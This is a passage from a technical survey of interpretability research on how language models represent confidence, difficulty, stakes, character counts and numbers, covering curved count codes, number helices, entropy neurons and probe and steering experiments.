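| Olympic medals | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

On TriviaQA the text classifier did better than the direction in five of the six models, so the direction's good score there is not evidence that the model assesses its own knowledge. The other factual questions provide better evidence, because their topics and wording were different and the direction usually did better than the text classifier.

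The direction did not carry over to GSM8K, where problems take several steps of reasoning and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 across the six models. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did predict success on it, so the failure can't be due only to the fact that, at the end of the question, the model has not yet done the steps where it might go wrong. As in the TruthfulQA experiments, directions from different datasets were often nearly perpendicular.

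Some of the models occasionally wrote "I don't know", even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest scores along the direction, below those the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. Among Mistral's correct answers about birth years, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. This is consistent with confidence, but the direction could also be measuring how famous someone is.

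Scores rise from "I don't know" through wrong answers to right answers, which is some evidence of a graded signal because training used only two labels. But the training data counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so those questions shifted the average for wrong answers towards themselves and helped determine the learned direction. A better test would be to leave them out of training and check whether they still scored lowest. The score is also a projection of the raw vector, so it can change with the vector's length as well as its direction, and the main experiments don't separate the two.

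### Difficulty

A question that a model usually gets wrong is difficult for that model, so the accuracy probes described above also measure difficulty. Difficulty for people is different, because models usually solve some problems that most people find hard and fail at some that most people find easy.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how difficult problems are for humans and for language models. For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human performance. Probes were substantially worse at predicting ratings based on language models' performance. The ratings include intermediate levels of difficulty, but a rank correlation only tests whether the predictions are in the right order, not whether the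 distances between them are right.

The two kinds of rating are hard to compare because they came from different sets of problems. Competition problems range from easy exercises to very hard puzzles, while a set of school problems covers a narrower range, so a probe has less variation to predict. Competition difficulty also correlates with visible features of the text, such as advanced topics. The text classifier's success on TriviaQA suggests that such features could contribute substantially to a probe's accuracy. To show that a model computes difficulty, a probe would have to beat a text-only classifier, preferably on topics missing from the probe's training data.

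Lugoloobi and Russell also steered models along the difficulty direction, and pushing activations towards "easier" improved accuracy. The direction therefore affects how models solve problems, but it may do so by changing something other than an estimate of difficulty, such as how the model sets out its solution.

### Stakes and urgency

The evidence on urgency is thin, and most of it concerns related quantities. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise those that could lead to significant harm. The probes also worked on realistic conversations, about as well as medium-sized language models set up for the same task. They learned to separate high stakes from low stakes, so their success doesn't show whether a probe's reading rises gradually with the stakes.

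Urgency also differs from high stakes. Choosing a pension has high stakes but can often wait until next month. A probe trained on stakes could miss the urgency of catching a bus that leaves in two minutes, because catching it rarely matters much.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) comes closest to a graded test. The researchers found directions in one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotion words such as "afraid" and "calm". They then varied the painkiller dose a user claimed to have taken. As the claimed dose rose to dangerous levels, the projection onto the "afraid" direction increased and the projection onto "calm" decreased.

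Only the dose changed, so the topic of the conversation cannot explain this result. The result is good evidence that the model's activations change by degrees as danger increases. But an overdose becomes more urgent as it becomes more dangerous, so the experiment cannot separate urgency from danger, and fear may increase with either. A direct test of urgency would independently vary the time available and the possible harm over several levels each, and measure both the projection and the length of the vector.

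## Counts and numbers carried by curved patterns

Unlike confidence and urgency, which researchers have to study through ratings, models' own reports or a few labels, counts and numbers have exact values that can be checked. Researchers can therefore compare the activations at every value and see what shape they form. In the cases studied most closely, the shape is a curve rather than a straight line.

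### How a language model counts characters

Emails, source code and old books often break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to count the characters in the current line, but its input is a series of tokens with no explicit character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

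The model represents the count with a tuned code, even though a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence for a line code. The researchers broke the activations down into features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten that each responded to a range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active, and the ranges became wider as the count rose.

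Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, not the straight line expected from a line code, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The ten tuned features reproduced this curve closely, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same activations. Each feature corresponds to a point on the curve, and a count between two points activates both features.

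A linear probe can do well on a curve because it only needs a direction along which the values rise fairly steadily. Suppose the values are evenly spaced around half a circle, from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The first coordinate falls from 1 to −1, and a linear regression on it predicts the value with an R² of 0.986, almost the same as the score for Haiku.

### Why a curve separates neighbouring values better

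The model has to distinguish a line of 42 characters from one of 43, and noise in the activations makes this harder if the two vectors are close together. Suppose no vector can be longer than 1. A straight line can then run only from −1 to 1, so 150 evenly spaced counts are 0.013 apart. A circle of radius 1 has a circumference of 6.28, which puts them 0.042 apart. With four dimensions, a curve can go around one circle once while going around another five times:

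(cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t) / √2

Every vector on this curve still has length 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.15 apart, about 11 times as far as on the line.

A longer line would also spread the counts out, but some of the vectors would have to be very long, and normalisation would then undo much of the benefit. For example, if the line starts at the origin, RMSNorm turns every count into the same vector. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions.

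A drawback of the curve is that some distant values resemble each other. In the four-dimensional example, the cosine similarity of two vectors is −0.10 when they are 15 counts apart but rises back to 0.65 when they are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of fall and rebound in Haiku, which they call ringing. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelling the rest. Ringing therefore seems to result from fitting many values into a few dimensions.

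### Comparing the count with the line width

A curve also makes it easier to compare two quantities. Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, at the token for the previous line break, and an attention module with several heads compares it with the current count. Each head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, then takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to the earlier token.

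These matrices can rotate a curve. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees around a circle, for both the count and the width, and a head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

score = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

When the line width is 50 characters and the count is 45, the score is 1, the highest possible. It drops to 0.87 if the count is 30 instead, and to −0.94 if the count is 45 but the width is 150. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when five characters remain, whatever the width. A one-dimensional code can't do this, because the dot product of two numbers is their product. A count of 45 would score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 6,750 with a width of 150, although only the first line is nearly full.

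Gurnee and colleagues found several heads in Haiku that rotate the curve in this way, each by a different amount. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguished every value in the relevant range. The sum also traced a curve that lay mostly in two dimensions.

The model then has to work out whether the next word fits. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, and on real text it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough here because the range of values is much smaller.

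### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations to zero in the dimensions that contain it. This greatly increased the model's prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere.

In a second experiment, they changed the count without changing the text. The last line of the prompt had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for the true count, added the average for another count c, and repeated this for many values of c:

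new activation = old activation − average(42) + average(c)

They did this in three early layers, and at the last two tokens to keep the counts consistent. Altering only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. The experiment covers intermediate values, unlike the confidence experiments on Gemma, which used vectors from the two ends of the scale. However, it used a single prompt, and it doesn't show that the curvature itself matters, since moving in a straight line within the six dimensions might have worked too.

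The researchers also disrupted the model's prediction by inserting "@@", a marker in records of changes to source code, into ordinary prose. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", so the insertion drew them away from the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech researchers looked for the character count in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The table gives the results at each model's best layer.

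| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 62.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) |

In all of these models except GPT-2, the average activations formed a smooth path ordered by count. T-Tech also found features with hill-shaped responses in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with peaks spread across almost the whole line, so Haiku is not the only model that encodes counts this way.

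However, the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku, and three dimensions captured 94–98% of the variation in the stronger models. The probe's score did not reliably show how well a model predicted line breaks. The two Pythia models had similar scores, but the larger one predicted far more line breaks correctly. Gemma 3 4B had a poor score although its family predicted line breaks well, perhaps because a linear probe misses part of how the model represents the count.

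T-Tech used only one line width, so the characters used and remaining always added up to 150. A feature that peaks at 62 characters used could equally be tracking the 88 remaining. T-Tech also did not intervene on the activations.

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width and found that the curve emerged at about the time the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

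### Numbers on a helix

Language models also seem to represent written numbers along a curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vector for a number a as a fitted matrix C multiplied by a list of nine terms:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first term increases steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every T numbers. Together they form a helix with several circular motions instead of one. The table shows the angle of three numbers on each circle:

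| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133° |
| 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 137° |
| 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169° |

The short periods separate 37 from 38, which are almost identical on the longest period. Only the longest period and the linear term separate 37 from 47. Similarly, in decimal notation, the ones digit separates 37 from 38 and the tens digit separates 37 from 47.

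Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on three models that could add numbers below 100. In one experiment, they gave GPT-J a sum such as 52 + 25 and replaced the activation vector at 52 with one for 37. If the model uses that vector, the logit for 62 should rise. The real vector for the new number raised the logit of the new answer by an average of 8.34 at the best layer, and a vector from the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the linear term raised it by 6.83, but a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

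For addition, then, the periodic terms matter much more than the linear one. They also suit addition because angles add. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for numbers ending in 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the answer at the last token but could not isolate the step that produces it.

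The helix is probably not the whole representation. When GPT-J had to divide by 5 and round down, the helix and the polynomial both scored 4.55, while the first nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, scored 5.24. These components also did better than the helix when the model had to multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

Periodic patterns alone are weaker evidence than these interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number occurs in training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings at all. A peak shows only that the average vectors for different last digits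 differ, but individual vectors can still overlap.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested probes designed around periodic patterns on numbers in ordinary sentences, holding out some numbers from training. The probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time in most layers of six models, better than earlier probes. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most other layers, so the model represents numbers in largely the same way throughout.

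### Linear or logarithmic spacing

Researchers also disagree about how models space numbers. With linear spacing, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 90 and 100. With logarithmic spacing, equal ratios give equal distances, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two conflicting results from 2025. AlQuabeh and colleagues examined the main directions of variation and found logarithmic spacing, but Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes and concluded that the spacing was linear.

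Cacioli used representational similarity analysis, measuring the distance between the activation vectors for every pair among 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and comparing these distances with those predicted by logarithmic and linear spacing. In the upper half of Llama 3 8B's layers, the measured distances had a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 with the logarithmic predictions and 0.51–0.69 with the linear ones. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper is named after Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size.

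Cacioli argues that the two earlier results are compatible because the methods behind them measure different things. Similarity analysis depends on distances across the whole range, while a linear probe only has to recover each value. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short stretch. The logarithm rises by 0.69 from 1 to 2, but by only 0.0110 from 90 to 91 and 0.0101 from 99 to 100, so the steps between 90 and 100 are nearly equal.

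This explains only part of a linear probe's success over a wide range. If the activations contained only the logarithm, a linear regression would predict the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with an R² of about 0.76. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a probe can combine several of them to straighten the curve. Cacioli's own probe had 4,096 inputs and only 26 numbers to fit, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer, so its results don't settle the question.

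The analysis also could not detect most of the helix's periodic structure, because every number tested above 15 was a multiple of 10, and all multiples of 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Cacioli notes that similarity analysis cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions of large values. The features with widening ranges in Haiku would probably produce such a compression.

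Logarithmic spacing did not guarantee that a model could use the quantity. Llama and Mistral also compressed the spacing of durations and distances but compared them no better than chance, although mixed units such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" may have caused the poor performance. At layer 5, when Cacioli moved Llama's activations along a magnitude direction, number comparisons changed four times as much as when he moved them along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. This intervention followed a straight line, so it could have missed a curved code in the later layers.

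### Whether confidence and salience follow curves

The linear probes in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* predicted stated confidence well, but they could have done so even if the activations followed a curve. A more direct test would be to average the activations for each of the ten confidence classes and check whether the averages fall on a straight line.

Confidence may have a simpler code than a character count. A model has to tell 42 characters from 43, but reporting confidence on a ten-class scale takes much less precision. Salience could also have a simpler code if the model only has to rank inputs roughly. In Haiku, quantities with smaller ranges needed fewer dimensions and less curvature.

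Cho and colleagues found no sign of a curve in their study of right and wrong answers. Classifiers with curved boundaries scored within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe in nine models. Using two or three centres for each class instead of one made the results slightly worse, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster. But the averages of two classes always lie on a line, so a study with only two labels can't show what path the activations take between them.

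Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a curved code for uncertainty in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one matched that distribution, including its spread. Activations for different means traced one curve, and activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 traced another.

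Sarfati and colleagues also tested the effect of curvature by trying to change the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 made the predicted distribution much wider on the way. Moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A straight steering vector can therefore change a model's uncertainty even when the researcher intends to change something else. Uncertainty here means the spread of random numbers, which differs from the chance that an answer is wrong.

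*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The model worked out which weekday falls a given number of days after another, and it was less certain when the number was larger. For each number, the activations for the weekdays formed a circle, and the circles for larger numbers lay farther along a curved cylinder. Position along the cylinder might represent either uncertainty or the number of days added, because the two rose together.

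Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the nearest point on the curve is the model's estimate of the count, and that the length of the activation's projection into the six dimensions is its confidence in that estimate. This is geometrically plausible, because conflicting estimates would shorten the projection. An equal mix of two unit vectors has a length of 0.87 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0.5 if they are 120 degrees apart. Length within those six dimensions could therefore encode confidence even if the length of the whole vector stayed the same. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, and they list how the model handles uncertainty in its counting among their open questions.

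No one seems to have done a comparable search for curved or tuned codes of salience or urgency. Anthropic's experiment with increasing painkiller doses included intermediate levels of danger, but it measured projections onto fixed emotion directions, which cannot show whether the activations followed a line or a curve.

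## Neurons that set output confidence through normalisation

Researchers know in some detail how a few neurons adjust a language model's certainty about the next token. A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of a feedforward network, and it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights that hardly favoured any token over another. They were called entropy neurons because changing their activation changed the entropy of the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these neurons work mainly by increasing the norm of the residual stream just before the model normalises it.

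### How a longer vector lowers confidence

Suppose the stream holds (3, 4, 0) at the end of the last layer, and the output weights for three tokens are (0, 5, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (4, −3, 0). The third weight is always zero, so nothing on the third axis can affect a logit directly. An entropy neuron adds 12 along that axis:

| Step | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 12) |
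| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Rescaled to length 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.23, 0.31, 0.92) |
| Logits | (4, 2, 0) | (1.54, 0.77, 0) |
| Top probability | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The normalisation divides by 13 instead of 5, so every logit shrinks to 5/13 of its former value. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities are closer together. In general, if the rest of the stream has length r and the neuron adds a component of length a at right angles to it, the logits shrink by the factor

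r / √(r² + a²)

The effect is graded. Adding 5 instead of 12 would lower the top probability only to 0.77.

In a real model the ranking of tokens can change slightly, because the directions that the output weights almost remove still have a small effect on the logits. LayerNorm also adds a learned bias after the division, so the bias's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest.

Lower confidence can improve a model's predictions. The training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the first token in the example is correct, the neuron raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.52. If the third is correct, it lowers the loss from 4.14 to 2.06. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the neuron reduces the average loss when the model's top prediction is wrong more than about 15% of the time.

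Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 2378 of the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted well and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaved the same way.

### Finding and testing the neurons

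Stolfo and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for last-layer neurons that combined large output weights with little direct effect on the choice of token. They measured the direct effect by taking the cosine between a neuron's output weights w and each token's output weights wₜ, and computing the variance across the vocabulary:

LogitVar = Varₜ [ wₜ · w / (‖wₜ‖ ‖w‖) ]

A neuron whose effect on the logits has low variance adds nearly the same amount to each one, and the softmax cancels most of what it adds. Large weights suggest that such a neuron is useful anyway, because training penalises them. Six neurons stood out for having both low variance and large weights.

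To find out where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which maps the residual stream to logits. This ranks perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the effect drops almost to zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in the last dozen or so directions, called the effective null space.

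Surprisingly, a model that has to tell apart 50,257 tokens leaves some of its 768 directions nearly unused. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may be part of the reason. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had output weights that responded less to the weakest ten or so directions than those of an otherwise identical version trained without it.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether the neurons act through normalisation. They used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many texts, and measured the change in loss twice, once with LayerNorm recomputing its divisor after the ablation (the total effect) and once with the divisor held at its original value (the direct effect). In the example above, replacing the 12 with 0 while still dividing by 13 leaves the logits at (1.54, 0.77, 0), so the direct effect is zero and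 normalisation accounts for the whole change.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B have similar neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect goes through the logits directly.

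### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which are last-layer neurons that change confidence without relying on vector length. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. This moves the output distribution towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the output was closer to those frequencies when the model was less certain.

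These neurons can change which token has the highest logit. If the logits are (4, 2, 0) and the second token is much more common than the first, a neuron might add (−1.5, 1.5, 0), giving (2.5, 3.5, 0). Dividing all the logits by the same positive number would not change their order.

One neuron in Pythia 410M suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones, yet this brought the output closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur.

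### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their GPT-2 models in which a constant replaces LayerNorm's divisor. They compared the original GPT-2 Medium, the version without LayerNorm, and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The same three neurons ranked as the strongest entropy neurons in all three.

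Ablating the three neurons together in the original model lowered its output entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed measurably. The neurons still had large output weights and wrote mostly into the null space, but what they wrote there no longer affected the logits.

The control showed a weaker effect than the original, so fine-tuning alone made the neurons less effective, but it can't explain why the effect vanished entirely. The algebra predicts this disappearance, since a component that the output weights ignore can affect the logits only through the divisor. The experiment adds evidence that these neurons have no direct effect large enough to matter in this model.

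How much the model depends on these neurons is less clear. The version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm was clearly overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, 12% lower than the original's 2.86, and this drop was far larger than the one from ablating three neurons. Its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.034, up from about 0.02. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues conclude that losing these neurons only partly explains the overconfidence.

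GPT-2 XL doesn't fit the pattern, because removing LayerNorm did not make it more confident than its fine-tuned control (an entropy of 2.38 against 2.36). Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating its top three entropy neurons had the opposite effect to ablation in the smaller models, but they describe the effect as an increase in confidence, which is also what they report for GPT-2 Medium.

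### A line code that works through length

An entropy neuron's activation is a line code, because it sets how far the residual stream extends along one fixed direction. This projection changes the output by changing the stream's length. A pure length code would not work, because normalisation would cancel it. To lower confidence, the extra length has to lie in directions that the output weights map to approximately zero.

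Normalisation fixes the vector's total length, which lets a line code lower the model's confidence in whichever token is leading. In the example, the third axis takes up some of that length, so the part that the output weights act on shrinks from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.23, 0.31). Its direction, which selects the token, stays the same, while its length, which sets the confidence, decreases.

The length of the whole stream is therefore a poor measure of output confidence, even where this mechanism operates. For example, the vector (30, 40, 0) is longer than (3, 4, 12) but gives a more confident prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that longer vectors go with higher entropy, which is the direction entropy neurons would produce. But their correlation covers the last quarter of the layers, and the entropy neurons studied so far are all in the final layer.

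Some entropy neurons can also raise confidence. In one of Stolfo and colleagues' experiments, suppressing two of the six in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the output's entropy. If the stream already has a component in the null space, a neuron can raise confidence by cancelling part of it. For example, adding −7 along the third axis to (3, 4, 12) gives (3, 4, 5), which shortens the vector from 13 to 7.1 and raises the top probability from 0.60 to 0.77.

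### What activates entropy neurons

Repeated text is the best-studied trigger. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model became much more confident during the repeat, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. When the researchers held neuron 2378 down to its average activation during the first occurrence, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was at most 20%. The neuron evidently limits how confident the model becomes when it copies.

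Induction heads help to activate this neuron. Its average activation during the repeat was about 9, and disabling the most important head reduced it to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average output during repeats left the activation at about 8, so most of the signal indicates that text is repeating, regardless of the particular token. Supplying that signal during the first pass had little effect, so it was not enough by itself. For five of the six neurons, the heads' influence also seems to pass through later layers before reaching them.

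Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found a similar connection between induction heads and entropy neurons when models answer questions from documents in the prompt. In three models, ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, while ablating random heads left it nearly unchanged. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, but ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer did not.

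Induction heads thus lower entropy by supporting the copied answer but also raise it by activating entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that a correct answer copied from a document can therefore look uncertain. They multiplied entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were, which improved the detection of unsupported answers. For Llama 2 7B on one set of questions, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72. This improvement is weak evidence about entropy neurons, because the inactivity measure alone reached 0.67 to 0.73 across four settings.

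### Evidence from newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying in five models, the largest being Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A typical prompt contained the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by "Paris is the capital of" for the model to complete. The model could copy the false statement, give the answer it had learned or give some other answer, and mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed which of these it did in only 0.1–1.0% of cases. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, such changes were still more frequent than with at least 98% of random sets of neurons.

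Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons inhibit copying, but the results are mixed. In Llama 3 8B, ablating these neurons turned 6.2% of the "other" answers into copies, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. For answers the model had learned, the figures were 0.5% and 0.9%.

The normalisation mechanism predicts a small effect, because the models always gave their most probable token, and shrinking all the logits equally doesn't change which token that is. Any change of answer must come from something else, such as the neurons' remaining direct effect on the logits. This direct effect could also explain why forcing the neurons to extremely high activations changed 99.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers. When the null-space component is very large, the rest of the normalised vector is close to zero, and even a tiny direct effect can determine the answer.

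Llama 3 8B also differs from GPT-2 in that its entropy neurons have smaller output weights than other neurons, so they would need high activations to lengthen the residual stream much. Tighidet and colleagues did not measure how much of these neurons' effect depends on normalisation, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker in Llama 3 than in Llama 2.

Entropy neurons probably don't cause the differences in confidence between a base model and its post-trained versions, which have had further training to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar output weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. But it compared only the weights, and post-training could change how strongly the same neurons are activated. Entropy neurons also adjust only the output probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal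 Confidence* distinguishes this adjustment from the earlier computation behind the confidence a model states.

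## Experiments that change length and direction separately

An entropy neuron changes both the length and the direction of the residual stream, and so does adding a steering vector, as in the experiments on stated confidence. To find out which change matters, researchers have to alter either length or direction while holding the other fixed, or give a probe only one of the two.

### Probes on directions and lengths

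In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on raw activation vectors, on the same vectors rescaled to unit length, and on their lengths alone. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four collections of text, each with two labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy averaged over the seven models. Guessing would score about 50%.

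| Collection | Labels | Raw vector | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | true or false | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | positive or negative | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | positive or negative | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Rescaling changed the accuracy by no more than 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and collection. In six of the models, length hardly varied, which may explain why length alone did poorly there. Its standard deviation at the last token of a prompt was only 6–9% of the average. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the standard deviation was 53% of the average, and length alone still scored only 47–52%.

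Length could still encode how strongly a text belongs to its class, and this experiment would not have detected that. Suppose mild praise gives the vector (3, 4), strong praise (6, 8), mild criticism (4, −3) and strong criticism (8, −6). Both mild opinions have length 5 and both strong ones have length 10, so length encodes the strength of the opinion perfectly. But a probe given only the length can't distinguish praise from criticism, while a probe given the vectors scaled to unit length makes no mistakes. Aparin and Gaintseva found the same results. Testing for a length code would require ratings of how positive or how toxic each text is.

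Length carries a little information about some other properties, such as a token's part of speech. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja trained probes to identify part of speech in Pythia 410M. Probes given the full vector scored 82.3%, those given only direction scored 81.6%, and those given only length scored 29.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The length probes did best in the early layers and the last one, and were close to chance in the middle of the network.

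### Steering by angle and by length

Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and a concept has the direction (1, 0), so the cosine between them is 0.6. There are two simple ways to raise the cosine to 0.8. Rotating the vector gives (4, 3) and keeps its length at 5. Adding 2.33 along the first axis gives (5.33, 4), which points the same way but has length 6.67. In general, if addition raises the cosine from c to γ, it multiplies the length by

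√((1 − c²) / (1 − γ²))

If a vector starts at right angles to the concept, additive steering lengthens it by only 0.5% when the target is 0.1, but by 40% when the target is 0.7.

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two with this formula:

new vector = β · r · (γs + √(1 − γ²) · v)

Here r is the original length, s is the concept's direction, and v is the direction of the part of the stream that is perpendicular to s. The target cosine γ sets the angle and β sets the length. They applied this at every token, three-quarters of the way through each network. They measured the damage to the model's other abilities with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The table compares keeping the original length with increasing it by 20%. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model. The task scores measure, in percentage points, how far steering moved the answers or text towards the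 concept.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task score, same length | Task score, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
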